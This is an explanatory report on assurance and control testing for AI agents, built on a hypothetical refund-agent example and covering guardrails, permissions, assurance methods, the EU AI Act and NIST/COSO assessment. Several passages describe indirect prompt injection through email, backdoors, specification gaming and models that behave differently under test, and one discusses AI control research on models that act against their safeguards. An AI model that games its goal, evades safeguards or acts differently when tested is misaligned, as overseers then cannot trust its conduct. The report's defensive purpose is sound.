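# Assurance and control testing for AI systems

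## Controls, guardrails, permissions and assurance: the basic ideas

Control testing for AI systems checks whether the measures meant to keep a system within set limits work as their owners expect. Assurance is the wider work of gathering, judging and sharing such evidence so that people who did not run the tests can justifiably trust a claim about the system. Both ideas are older than AI. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy and spread to cyber security and quality management, as the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) recounts.

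Much of the current interest is in AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. A program that puts every email through the same fixed steps is a workflow rather than an agent, even if one step uses a language model.

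### One refund request, from email to log

Reid and colleagues found that, by mid-2026, some organisations were developing tightly limited agents to resolve customer queries. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent of this kind, which reads customers' emails and order records and may issue refunds of up to $100. A customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back.

The harness places the email in the model's input, next to the shop's standing instructions. Both are text, so the model receives a stranger's words in much the same form as the shop's instructions. The shop may therefore filter incoming email for passages that read like commands to the model. Such a filter is a guardrail, a check on what enters a model, what leaves it or what it does, usually based on content or context. A second guardrail might check the agent's draft reply and hold it back if it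 promises something the shop does not offer. People use the word "guardrail" loosely. The UK government's guide applies it to regulation, while Reid and colleagues use it, among other things, for checks that keep an agent's answers based on the documents it has retrieved.

The model needs the order record to decide about the lamp, so it produces a tool call, which is structured output that names a tool and the values to give it, here an order number. The harness runs the lookup and returns the record. The model then produces a second tool call, which proposes a refund of $64 on that order. No money has moved yet, because a language model can only produce output that another program treats as a request.

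That other program is the shop's refund service, which is conventional software. It checks that the agent's credential covers refunds, that the order belongs to this customer and that the amount is no more than $100, and only then instructs the payment provider. Each thing the agent may do is a permission. Together, these rules form the permission model, which sets the data, tools and actions the agent may use, and on whose authority. Here the agent acts on the shop's authority, so a customer can ask for $500 but cannot raise the limit. The same principle applies in ordinary offices. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulebook for federal agencies, describes a system in which only people acting within the scope of their authority approve and execute transactions.

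The refund service is also an enforcement point, a place in the system that can stop a request or an action. The shop can write "never refund more than $100" into the model's instructions, and the model will probably comply most of the time, but the instruction can't block a call for $140. The service blocks that call because it compares the amount with the limit, and it returns the same result whatever led the model to make the call. When the US standards agency NIST invited advice on securing agents in early 2026, a deterministic layer of this kind was among the most-repeated requests, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). The timing of the check also matters. Reid and colleagues describe agents that make commitments beyond their current authority because software checked that authority at the start of a workflow but not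 again when the agent acted.

Last, the service writes a log entry recording the order, amount, time and credential. The log is only a record, so a monitor, which can be a person or a program, reads it or watches the agent live, and raises an alarm or halts the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, lists live monitoring, alerts, logging and a means of interrupting the agent as parts of the same job. GAO advises agencies to split authorising, processing, recording and reviewing among different people, so that no one person controls a whole transaction. By the same reasoning, the refund service should write the log entry. If the model wrote it, an error in the model's reading of the case would pass into the evidence.

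### Controls and their objectives

A control is any technical, human or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct an unwanted outcome. Controls include the email filter, the $100 cap, the monitor, the shop's written refund policy and the supervisor who looks at disputed cases. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sorts controls into three groups: those in the model itself, such as training that makes it harder to mislead; those in the system around the model, such as prompts, tool restrictions and monitoring; and human oversight, such as approval of consequential actions. A control's group doesn't indicate how strong it is. For example, a prompt instruction and a hard restriction on a tool both belong to the second group, but only the restriction holds when the model's output goes wrong.

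Testing a control requires a control objective, which states the outcome the control should secure in words precise enough to test. "Refunds should be reasonable" is too vague, but "No order receives more than $100 in refunds without a supervisor's approval" can be tested. Writing down this objective exposes a gap in the shop's arrangements. A service that checks each refund separately will allow two $90 refunds on a single $180 order, so the cap can work as programmed without meeting the objective. Auditors would call this a design fault. They would test separately for operating faults, such as someone switching the cap off for a week.

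### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

The most common way to sort controls is by when they act. ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard for information security, has three types. As the audit firm Schellman summarises them, preventive controls act before a threat occurs, detective controls when it occurs, and corrective controls after it. In the shop, the service's refusal to pay $140 is preventive. A nightly program that compares refunds with orders and flags any order with two refunds is detective. Recovering the second payment is corrective. Changing the service to add up all refunds on an order is also corrective, because GAO counts repairing the process behind an event, as well as the event itself, as corrective action.

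Other frameworks divide controls differently. GAO recognizes only preventive and detective controls, and treats correction as part of detection, reasoning that finding an error does little good unless somebody acts on it in time. Reid and colleagues divide controls into prevention and recovery, and put detection under recovery. They also distinguish foundational controls, such as logs and identity records, which stop nothing themselves but which other controls depend on.

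The three-way split is the most useful for a tester because detection and correction can fail independently. If the nightly program flags every duplicate that a tester plants, the program works. The tester needs a separate test to check whether anyone in the finance team opens the report the next morning.

The labels also depend on which event counts as unwanted. Suppose the shop holds every approved refund for an hour before sending the money. Reid and colleagues call this a cancellation window and class it as a recovery control. A monitor that spots a wrongful refund within that hour detects a bad approval and also prevents a loss. After the hour, the shop has to ask the recipient to return the money.

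GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient, and to make detection stronger and faster where prevention is impossible. This advice matters more with automation because agents work at machine speed, as Reid and colleagues stress, and a failure can spread faster than a person can step in. If a fault wrongly pays out $90 every minute, the shop loses $129,600 between one nightly check and the next. A human clerk with the same misunderstanding would make far fewer payments in that time, and a colleague might well notice.

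### From a test to assurance

A control test is any test of whether a control exists, is suitably designed and works in use. For example, if a tester sends the refund service 200 calls for amounts above $100 and the service refuses all 200, those refusals are evidence that the control works.

An evaluation interprets the evidence. The evaluator checks whether the tested copy of the service had the same settings as the live one, whether the calls included amounts in other currencies or an amount of $100.01, and whether any calls split a large refund into two small ones. The 200 refusals are fairly good evidence about single oversized requests. They are not evidence about split refunds, which the tester never tried, so a summary that reads "the refund limit passed all tests" would mislead anyone who took it to cover both.

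Assurance lets people who did not watch the test rely on its result. The shop's payment provider, its insurer or a regulator needs to know what the shop claims, what the tester did and how far the result applies. The UK government's guide divides assurance into measuring, evaluating and communicating, which closely matches this sequence. It also says that measurement and judgement should rest on agreed technical standards, since "without standards we have advice, not assurance". By that definition, much of what companies publish about their AI systems would count as advice.

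Definitions of assurance differ in scope. In their main text, Reid and colleagues limit it to checking whether controls work, as distinct from whether the agents themselves are reliable, but in their glossary they extend it to the safety and reliability of the whole system. The narrower kind is often easier to achieve. For example, the shop's model may misread one email in fifty, and the shop can still show that no misreading leads to a payment above $100. The same evidence doesn't establish that customers get the right answer.

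In AI research, "evaluation" often means the entire exercise, including the tests, as in established names such as "safeguard evaluation". Accountants use "assurance" more strictly. GAO says an internal control system gives "reasonable assurance, not absolute assurance", because people make mistakes, collude, and override the rules they administer. The refund cap has the same weakness, since somebody at the shop has the password that changes it.

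### Two meanings of "control"

Auditors and risk managers use "control" in the broad sense above. ISO/IEC 27002, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", wording taken from the general risk-management standard ISO 31000. The definition covers policies and habits as well as machinery. According to a note to the definition, controls may not always have the effect their owners intend or assume, which is why they are tested.

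AI safety researchers use the word "control" more narrowly, and usually without an article ("AI control" rather than "a control"). They mean safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, a paper by Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and two co-authors, summarises the idea in its title. Reid and colleagues describe a related approach, "treat-as-untrusted", in which an organisation assumes that any sufficiently capable agent, including its own, could be compromised, and contains it accordingly. Saying that a model "works against" a safeguard need not imply anything about its inner life. Reid and colleagues explain that they use such verbs to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and this report does the same.

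Safeguards in the researchers' sense are a subset of controls in the auditors' sense. In the refund agent example, an auditor would count the instruction "never refund more than $100" as a control, since it probably lowers the number of oversized requests. Researchers would not count it as a safeguard, because it works only if the model cooperates, and they assume it may not. The cap in the refund service meets both definitions, though the two professions would test it differently. An auditor might sample last quarter's refunds and look for any above the limit. A researcher might task a model with extracting as much money as possible, perhaps by splitting refunds, and see how far it gets. The researcher's test is a control evaluation, which is a control test that assumes the AI model itself may act against its safeguards.

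### Accident, attacker and model

Every control test depends on an assumption about where trouble comes from, even if the tester doesn't write it down. There are three possible sources.

The first is accident. The model misplaces a decimal point and proposes $90 for an item that cost $9.00, or it confuses two customers with the same surname. Nobody intends these errors, and they do not adapt to the controls, so a tester can learn a lot from a large sample of ordinary emails.

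A hostile person adapts. A fraudster may lie about a parcel, as fraudsters did to human clerks. They may also hide instructions in an email to make the model approve a refund. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive inside material the model was only supposed to read. Or they may have tampered with the model earlier, by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. Average results on ordinary email are poor evidence of resistance to attack, because an attacker can keep trying until one message works.

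The model itself can also cause problems without an attacker. If the shop trained its agent to earn high satisfaction ratings, the agent might grant refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them, because customers who get refunds leave good ratings. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the model meets the literal terms of its goal in a way its designers did not want. In more serious cases, the model pursues aims that conflict with its owner's and gets around the safeguards. Tests for this have a difficulty that tests for the other problems don't, because the model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test.

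Published lists of threats do not all divide the field this way. NIST's request covers attacks during training or use, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat. The first two come from a hostile person, and accident has no separate category, as one would expect in a document about security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, comes closer to the division used here. It lists attacks by malicious actors, accidental harm from misaligned actions, and agents that pose an insider threat to the organisation using them. Its second category shows that accident and misalignment can be hard to separate. An agent may pay an improper refund because of a slip or because of a badly chosen training goal, and a reviewer can rarely tell which from a single log entry.

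For some controls, the cause of a bad tool call hardly matters. The refund service refuses a call for $140 whether it resulted from a misread price, a fraudster's hidden text or the model's own training. The email filter can catch the hidden text, but an honest customer's email that the model then misreads contains nothing for it to catch. A shop that tested the filter only against fraudsters would have no evidence about the other two cases.

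## The main assurance methods and what each can show

A control test provides evidence about one control. To assure a whole system, an organisation also needs other methods, many of them older than AI. The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a 2023 guide from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), defines eight. It doesn't list red teaming, in which people or systems try to defeat a safeguard, as one of the eight, but red teaming fits its extra category of "other ongoing testing". The table adds red teaming and takes its stages from the guide.

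| Method | What it examines | Yardstick | Stage | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Likely effects on people, rights or the environment | The assessor's judgement of which effects matter | Planning to live use | A reasoned forecast |
| Impact evaluation | Effects that have occurred | The likely situation without the system | Live use and retirement | An estimate of the change |
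| Bias audit | Data and outcomes for different groups | A measure of unfair difference | Development to live use | Results by group |
| Performance testing | Outputs on chosen cases | A numerical target set in advance | Design to live use | Scores and test logs |
| Red teaming | Behaviour under attack | Any breach counts | Every stage | Working attacks, or a record of failed ones |
| Formal verification | A mathematical description of a system | A precisely stated property | Design to live use | A proof, or a case that breaks the property |
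| Compliance audit | Records and conduct | Internal rules or the law | Every stage | Findings against each rule |
| Certification | A product, organisation or person | A published standard | Data preparation to live use | A certificate from an independent body |
| Conformity assessment | A product or service and its documents | Specified requirements | Design to live use | A declaration or certificate |

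*Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) sorts these methods into two families. It was published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), as the government unit that compiled the portfolio was then called. "Compliance assurance" compares a system with an existing standard, and includes audit, certification and formal verification. "Risk assurance" is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and what harm it might do, and includes impact assessment, bias audit and red teaming. CDEI warned that people confuse the two, for example by expecting an audit to discover risks that no standard mentions.

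### Effects on people

Before launching its refund agent, the shop could write an impact assessment describing who would be harmed when the agent is wrong and who would lose out even when it is right. For instance, a customer without email may wait longer on the phone if the shop moves its clerks elsewhere. A risk assessment overlaps with this but starts from possible failures, how likely they are and how bad they would be. It might miss the customer's longer wait, which can happen without any failure. Both assessments are forecasts, so they can justify building a control but can't establish that it works or that the harm will stay as small as predicted.

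An impact evaluation examines what happened after a system was deployed. Suppose complaints fall from 4% of orders to 3% in the quarter after the agent's launch. If the shop changed couriers in the same month, the drop may be due to fewer lamps arriving broken rather than to the agent. Sending a random half of the emails to human clerks would separate the agent's effect from the courier's. The result would still apply only to the version of the agent that ran during the trial, and it would come too late for customers whom that version had already treated badly.

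Bias audits grew partly out of sociology experiments in which researchers sent employers equally good CVs under different names. The shop can test its agent in the same way, using pairs of complaints that are identical except for the customer's name. It can also compare outcomes across groups of real customers, commonly with the impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the rate of the most favoured group. If the agent grants 72% of claims written in fluent English and 54% of the rest, the ratio is 54/72, or 0.75. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove unfair treatment. The two groups may have sent in different kinds of claim, which the matched pairs rule out as an explanation.

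New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools and specifies the impact ratio as the measure. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by two research and advocacy organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports that several assurance practitioners criticised this choice, partly because the ratio takes no account of accuracy. For example, a refund agent that wrongly rejected nine out of ten valid claims from every group would score a perfect 1.

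### Scores, attacks and proofs

A performance test measures accuracy. The shop might take 1,000 old emails for which it knows the right decision, set a target of 97% and find that the agent decides 980 correctly. This is good evidence about emails like those in the sample, but not about hostile emails or emails about products the shop has started selling since. A predictable test can also be gamed. As Groves and colleagues recall, US regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that made their diesel engines perform better under emissions-test conditions.

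Red teaming tests how the agent handles the hostile emails. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes it in its catalogue of techniques as a structured adversarial evaluation by a dedicated team. Such a team might soon get the refund agent to pay a split refund on a single order, and one success would prove that the breach is possible. A hundred failed attempts would be much less conclusive, because the agent might be robust or the team might have been unskilled, short of time or looking in the wrong place. A red team's success rate also doesn't predict how often customers will cheat, since most customers, unlike the team, aren't trying to.

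Within limits, formal verification can rule out a breach altogether, which no number of sample calls can do. Suppose the shop repairs its refund service so that it keeps a running total *T* of the agent's refunds on each order, starting at zero. When the agent requests a positive amount *a*, the service pays only if *T* + *a* ≤ 100, and then replaces *T* with *T* + *a*. We want to prove that *T* never exceeds 100. This is true at the start. If it is true before a call, it is also true afterwards, because a refused call leaves *T* unchanged and an accepted call raises it to 100 at most. *T* therefore stays within the limit after any number of calls, in any order, regardless of what the model outputs or whether someone has deceived it.

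The proof applies to a mathematical description of the service, which assumes that the service handles one call at a time. If the live service handles two $90 calls at once, both may read *T* as zero and both may pay. The property may also be the wrong one to prove, since a fraudster with false claims on twenty orders could still collect $2,000 without violating it. Some requirements, such as "this customer deserves a refund", can't be verified this way because nobody has a formula for them.

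### Audits and certificates

A compliance auditor checks whether people and systems followed the rules. At the shop, the auditor might draw 60 refunds from the last quarter and look in each file for a photo of the damage, a reply within five days and a supervisor's name beside any sum above $100. If all 60 files are in order, the shop has evidence that it follows its refund policy, but not that the policy is any good. If the policy doesn't mention split refunds, the auditor can report a clean result while the shop loses money to them.

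Certification adds an independent body that attests that something has met a standard. The reader of a certificate needs to know what was certified. ISO 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, so a shop could hold the certificate while its agent refunded customers twice. A certificate for the agent would be stronger evidence about refunds, but only for the version that the certifier examined. Other certificates cover people, such as AI auditors who have passed a course. In accreditation, a national body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that certifiers are competent.

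The public seems to overestimate how much AI is certified. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

A conformity assessment checks whether a product or service meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act defines the term as the process of demonstrating that a "high-risk" AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

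The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces online, includes decisions about public benefits, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not shop refunds. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) excludes systems used exclusively for customer service from the credit category. The classification would change if the shop let customers pay in instalments and used the agent to judge whether they would repay.

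The shop would do the assessment for such a credit agent itself. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*, providers in every listed area except biometrics follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. (This is a third use of "control", meaning only that the provider does the checking.) Under *Annex VI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match that documentation. Most conformity assessments under the Act will therefore lack the independent third party that CDEI called essential to compliance assurance.

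The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law) or the official specifications that stand in for them. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. For AI in products with their own safety laws, such as toys and medical devices, the AI requirements become part of the product's existing assessment.

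None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay gives the standards bodies time to publish them. This matters to providers because a provider that follows a published standard is presumed to have met the corresponding duty, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

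The briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. They apply to the refund agent if the shop serves customers in the EU, because they cover systems that interact directly with people. The postponement did not include these systems, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system. A separate duty is to mark artificially generated text and other content. The Omnibus gives providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Neither duty requires a conformity assessment.

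The amended law also leaves a sizeable gap. Its duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market when they begin only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A shop that launched its credit agent in November 2027 and didn't change the design could run it for years without any conformity assessment. A system that has been assessed needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider planned and documented the change at the outset.

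### One test in three files

These methods overlap because they draw on each other's results. Suppose the agent tested on 1,000 emails now also decides on credit, and the shop has hired an outside certifier. The test result, 980 correct decisions, is a performance measurement. The shop puts the test report in its technical file, since the European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires test logs, dated and signed test reports, and an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system. An auditor reads the report to confirm that the shop tests every release, as its policy requires, and the certifier then reads both the report and the audit. A customer who sees a test, an audit and a certificate on the shop's website may count three separate reasons to trust the agent's decisions, although the audit and the certificate both draw on the same test report.

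Three files that report the same test score provide only one piece of evidence about accuracy. If the clerk who set the expected decisions for the test emails misunderstood the refund policy, the score is wrong in every file that repeats it. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of passing a bad agent. Three independent tests of that quality would all pass it with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A single test reported in three files still has a one in ten chance of passing it.

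An audit can establish that the test took place, that it used the version now in service and that nobody altered the figures. This makes the report more credible, but it does not make the sample of emails any larger or better chosen.

The AI Act's two procedures differ on this point. Under internal control, the provider reviews its own file again. The European Commission's text of *Annex VII*, which governs assessment by a notified body, says that the assessor may ask for further tests and must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate, if the provider's do not satisfy it. The notified body also makes periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. A fresh test by the notified body, on emails it chose and marked itself, would add a second piece of evidence, but a certificate based only on its reading of the provider's report would still rest on one test.

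### A profession without agreed methods

How reliable these documents are depends partly on who produces them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts who work on AI audits, model evaluations, technical standards or training. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance is meant to establish whether AI systems, and claims about them, deserve trust. But they disagreed about what the work consists of, and the study found no coherent set of activities that amounts to "AI assurance". They also disagreed about the word "audit". People with a background in financial services wanted to reserve it for a precise, regulated exercise, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever they sold to clients.

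The interviewees said the work requires knowledge of technology, law and policy, and risk management. Since hardly anybody has all three in depth, they favoured teams of specialists. They also doubted that skills carry over from one kind of system to another. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating increasingly autonomous systems are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that is roughly right, a firm's good record of checking chatbots is little evidence that it can check an agent that pays out money.

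Nearly all interviewees thought that certifying assurance professionals would help, but the study concludes that it is not a complete solution. Clients may be unable to tell a rigorous certificate from one that means little. Experienced practitioners have little reason to take an exam, so a certificate could become a sign that its holder is a beginner. Interviewees also disagreed about who should run certification schemes, and many suggested their own organisation.

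The study calls for caution because it draws on only fifteen people, many of whom sell assurance or training. They cannot represent a field that by one estimate includes more than 500 companies in the UK alone, and Groves and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is partial. The disagreement among participants is harder to discount, because many of them had a commercial interest in looking like an established profession and still described one that had not settled its methods.

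### The dispute over standard checklists

Shared standards are the obvious remedy, and the interviewees agreed on the need for them more than on anything else. With a standard list of checks, the auditor knows what to look for, the client knows what to provide, and a buyer can compare two products. The list also protects the auditor's independence, because a client can't easily negotiate over criteria that somebody else wrote. CDEI also argues that using common checks for common problems is more efficient, because each organisation can then focus on the problems specific to its case.

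The objection to predefined controls is that the risks specific to each system are the ones that matter. *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, which sets out the firm Synoptix's views on the website of the trade association techUK, argues that predefined controls cannot cover every risk because they ignore the characteristics of each model, dataset and use. It adds that organisations tend to divide the work by department, so nobody looks for a security breach that introduces bias. Synoptix prefers a structured argument, built for the particular system, that links each claim to its evidence. The firm presents this as its own approach and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the refund agent example supports the basic point. A checklist may well cover whether the agent has a spending limit, but it is much less likely to cover whether the limit applies to each payment or to each order.

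Practitioners complained that many checklists cover only whether a process exists, so a poor process earns the same tick as a good one. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that some criteria in ISO 42001 could be met with very little work or an enormous amount, and that the result was not much use "if I could build a Walmart between the two". Fixing this requires judging the quality of the process, which takes longer, costs more and makes results harder to compare. Tailoring the checklist to each use would not fix it, since a firm can tick a tailored box just as lazily. Some practitioners thought a weak standard was better than none because it was a first step, while others feared that assurance would shrink to a ritual.

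The dispute remains unsettled because, as Groves and colleagues note, there is no definitive evidence about which assurance activities work, and under what conditions. But the two sides are closer than they sound, because checklists can include what open-ended work finds. Groves and colleagues recommend general standards alongside narrower ones for particular systems and sectors, and one of their interviewees proposed templates for common applications. Once a red team had found the split refund, a template for refund agents could include the question "Does the limit apply to the order as a whole?", so shops without their own red team would be asked about it too.

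## How a control test is built and what its numbers mean

In a control test of a shop's refund limit, a tester tries to break the limit. The tester follows a written plan that sets out in advance what to try, on which system, and which results will count as failures. By contrast, a shop employee can tick the template question "Does the limit apply to the order as a whole?" after glancing at the refund policy.

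### A plan for one test

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) describes a framework for turning an organisation's goals and risks into technical requirements for an AI agent. Each "assurance requirement" specifies a claim, a test method, an acceptance criterion, a population, a workload, a version and a treatment of uncertainty. The table compares that list with a nine-step plan for testing the shop's repaired refund service, which adds up all the agent's refunds on an order.

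| Step | In the refund test | Nearest part of an AI-GRACE requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | No order receives more than $100 in refunds without a supervisor's approval | None (earlier stages of the framework supply it) |
| Testable claim | The service refuses every agent request that would take an order above $100 without approval | Claim |
| Population of cases | Five kinds of attempt: one large refund, a split refund, a refund in another currency, two requests at once, a retry after a timeout | Population and workload |
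| System version | Release 4.2 with the live settings | Version |
| Method | Send requests through the agent's harness and compare payments with the limit | Test method |
| Sample | 300 attempts, 60 of each kind, with random orders and amounts | Treatment of uncertainty, in part |
| Acceptance criterion | No payment above the limit | Acceptance criterion |
| Treatment of exceptions | Any overpayment fails the release; a refusal for an unrelated reason doesn't count | None |
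| Conclusion | The claim, version, result and margin of error | None (a separate "fit" rating) |

The framework is right to list workload, the amount and timing of traffic, as a separate item. Sending requests one at a time, no matter how many, will never reveal the overpayment that two simultaneous requests might cause.

Cuneo and colleagues also insist that tests use the agent's actual route to the systems it acts on. If the tester logs in to the refund service as an administrator and enters a $140 refund, a refusal shows little about the agent, which has a different credential and reaches the service through the harness.

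A test needs rules for exceptions because the service may refuse an attempt for reasons unrelated to the limit. If 40 of the test orders are too old for any refund, the service will refuse those 40 attempts even with the limit switched off. The tester can detect this by pairing each attempt above the limit with a permitted one on a similar order, which the service should pay. If the service refuses both, the attempt above the limit provides no evidence about the limit.

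The framework uses four ratings for its conclusions: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent and not yet demonstrated. In its worked example, a fictional bank's payment service is sufficient for existing customers, but its link to a new AI assistant is "not yet demonstrated". This last rating is useful because people can easily mistake untested controls for working ones. Cuneo and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated the framework empirically, so it's best read as a careful checklist rather than a method shown to improve decisions.

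### Design, implementation and operation

Auditors distinguish three stages in assessing a control: design effectiveness, implementation and operating effectiveness. A control's design is effective if the control would meet its objective when working as specified. The control is implemented if the live system contains it as the designers described. It has operated effectively if it worked as specified throughout a period of use.

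The original cap failed to stop split refunds because of a design fault, which a tester could have found just by reading the specification.

The repaired service could still fail at implementation. For example, the website's server might have the new release while the phone app's server still runs the old one. The tester should check the release and settings on every server, then try a split refund through each.

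Operating effectiveness is harder to test because it covers a period. Suppose somebody switches the limit off for one week in a 13-week quarter. A tester who tries the service on one randomly chosen day has a 12 in 13 chance of finding the limit working. Tests on ten different random days would still miss the outage about 43% of the time. A log of changes to the settings covers all 91 days, so it is better evidence of whether the limit stayed on than more tests would be, provided that the person who can switch off the limit can't also edit the log.

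NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft of its guide for assessors, makes a similar distinction. Assessors judge how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last phrase refers to the control's objective, so it also covers design faults.

### Examine, interview and test

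Pillitteri (2022), in *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, presents the final version of the guide, known as SP 800-53A. Its procedures break each control into statements that an assessor can find true or false, and then suggest evidence. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, adapt these procedures for contractors that hold sensitive government information, and explain the three methods on which they rely:

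- **Examine** means reading or inspecting things such as policies, designs, settings and logs. For the refund limit, this includes the specification and the log of changes.
- **Interview** means talking to the people involved. The assessor might ask the shop's engineers who can raise the limit and what happens when a supervisor is away.
- **Test** means operating a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. The 300 refund attempts are a test in this sense.

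Assessors can use each method to check the others. A supervisor may say in an interview that she reviews every refund above $100, while the log shows 40 approvals in one minute. An assessor who examined only the written policy would have found nothing wrong.

Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". Ross and Pillitteri explain that the second can mean a possible fault or that the assessor couldn't get enough information. A reader who sees only the label can't tell a broken limit from one that nobody managed to test. AI-GRACE's "not yet demonstrated" rating makes that distinction clear.

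Two settings determine how much work an assessor does. Depth is how rigorous and detailed the work is, and coverage is the number and types of things the assessor looks at. Each has three levels: basic, focused and comprehensive. NIST's *Assessing Enhanced Security Requirements for CUI*, a related guide, defines the levels for each method. In a basic test, the assessor knows what the refund service should do but nothing about its internal workings. In a focused test, the assessor also knows something of its architecture. In a comprehensive test, the assessor has the detailed design and the source code. Software engineers call these black-box, grey-box and white-box testing.

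Testing in greater depth can save a lot of guessing. An assessor with the source code might notice that the service converts euros to dollars after checking the limit instead of before. A black-box tester would find that fault only if they thought to try euros.

Basic coverage requires a representative sample. Focused coverage adds particularly important items, such as the server that handles most refunds. Comprehensive coverage requires those items and a "sufficiently large" sample. Under the guide, the organisation and its assessors decide what is sufficient. NIST has since replaced this guide but says the new procedures still derive from SP 800-53A (NIST, 2026).

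### What auditors expect from generative AI

SP 800-53A covers security and privacy controls in general. Financial auditors have newer guidance on generative AI from COSO, a joint initiative of five accounting and auditing bodies. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, organisations most commonly use COSO's 2013 framework to evaluate controls over financial reporting. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies that framework to systems whose outputs vary and can sound confident when they are wrong. Its basic advice is to treat each output as a claim that needs checking.

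An auditor will want more evidence if management relies on the AI. COSO's working definition of reliance is that management depends on AI outputs as part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control is well designed or works. For example, the shop's accountant might use a language model to match refunds with complaint files. If she approves the month's refunds based only on the model's matches, she relies on it. If she redoes a sample of the matches herself and records her review, she doesn't, and COSO says the evidence can be proportionately lighter.

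Where there is reliance, COSO expects a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, a clear reason for the choice of sample, an account of how the organisation resolved exceptions, and enough retained evidence to support the control. Much of this matches the nine-step plan. The prompt is the newer item, and it needs recording because a one-line change to the shop's instructions can alter the model's matches as much as a new software release.

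COSO lists five ways to validate an AI-enabled control: review by people, performance tests on chosen cases, comparison with other models or fixed rules, continuous monitoring of outputs, and independent validation by a third party. The choice of test cases matters. In one of COSO's examples, a legal team used a generative AI tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. An average over a sample of mostly clean PDFs would have hidden the problem.

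The guidance also suggests that organisations will increasingly replace a single pass or fail with tolerances, which are acceptable ranges for accuracy, data leakage, bias and other qualities. Tolerances suit the shop's email filter, which will always make some mistakes. They suit the refund limit less well, because any unapproved payment above $100 is a fault that somebody should find and fix. In either case, the shop has to set the tolerance before the test, because otherwise it could choose one to fit whatever result it gets.

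Deloitte reads the guidance as an extension of the 2013 framework rather than a prescriptive rulebook, and advises managers to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be enough. They will soon need to discuss sample size, which "sufficiently large" and "a clear rationale" don't specify but which can be calculated using statistics.

### What 300 refusals prove

The miss rate is the share of cases a control lets through out of all those it should stop. In the refund test, the service refused all 300 attempts, so the observed miss rate was zero. The true rate could still be above zero, since a service that misses one attempt in a thousand would usually pass the same test.

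To see how high the true rate could be, call it *p*. The service refuses any one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and it refuses *n* independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

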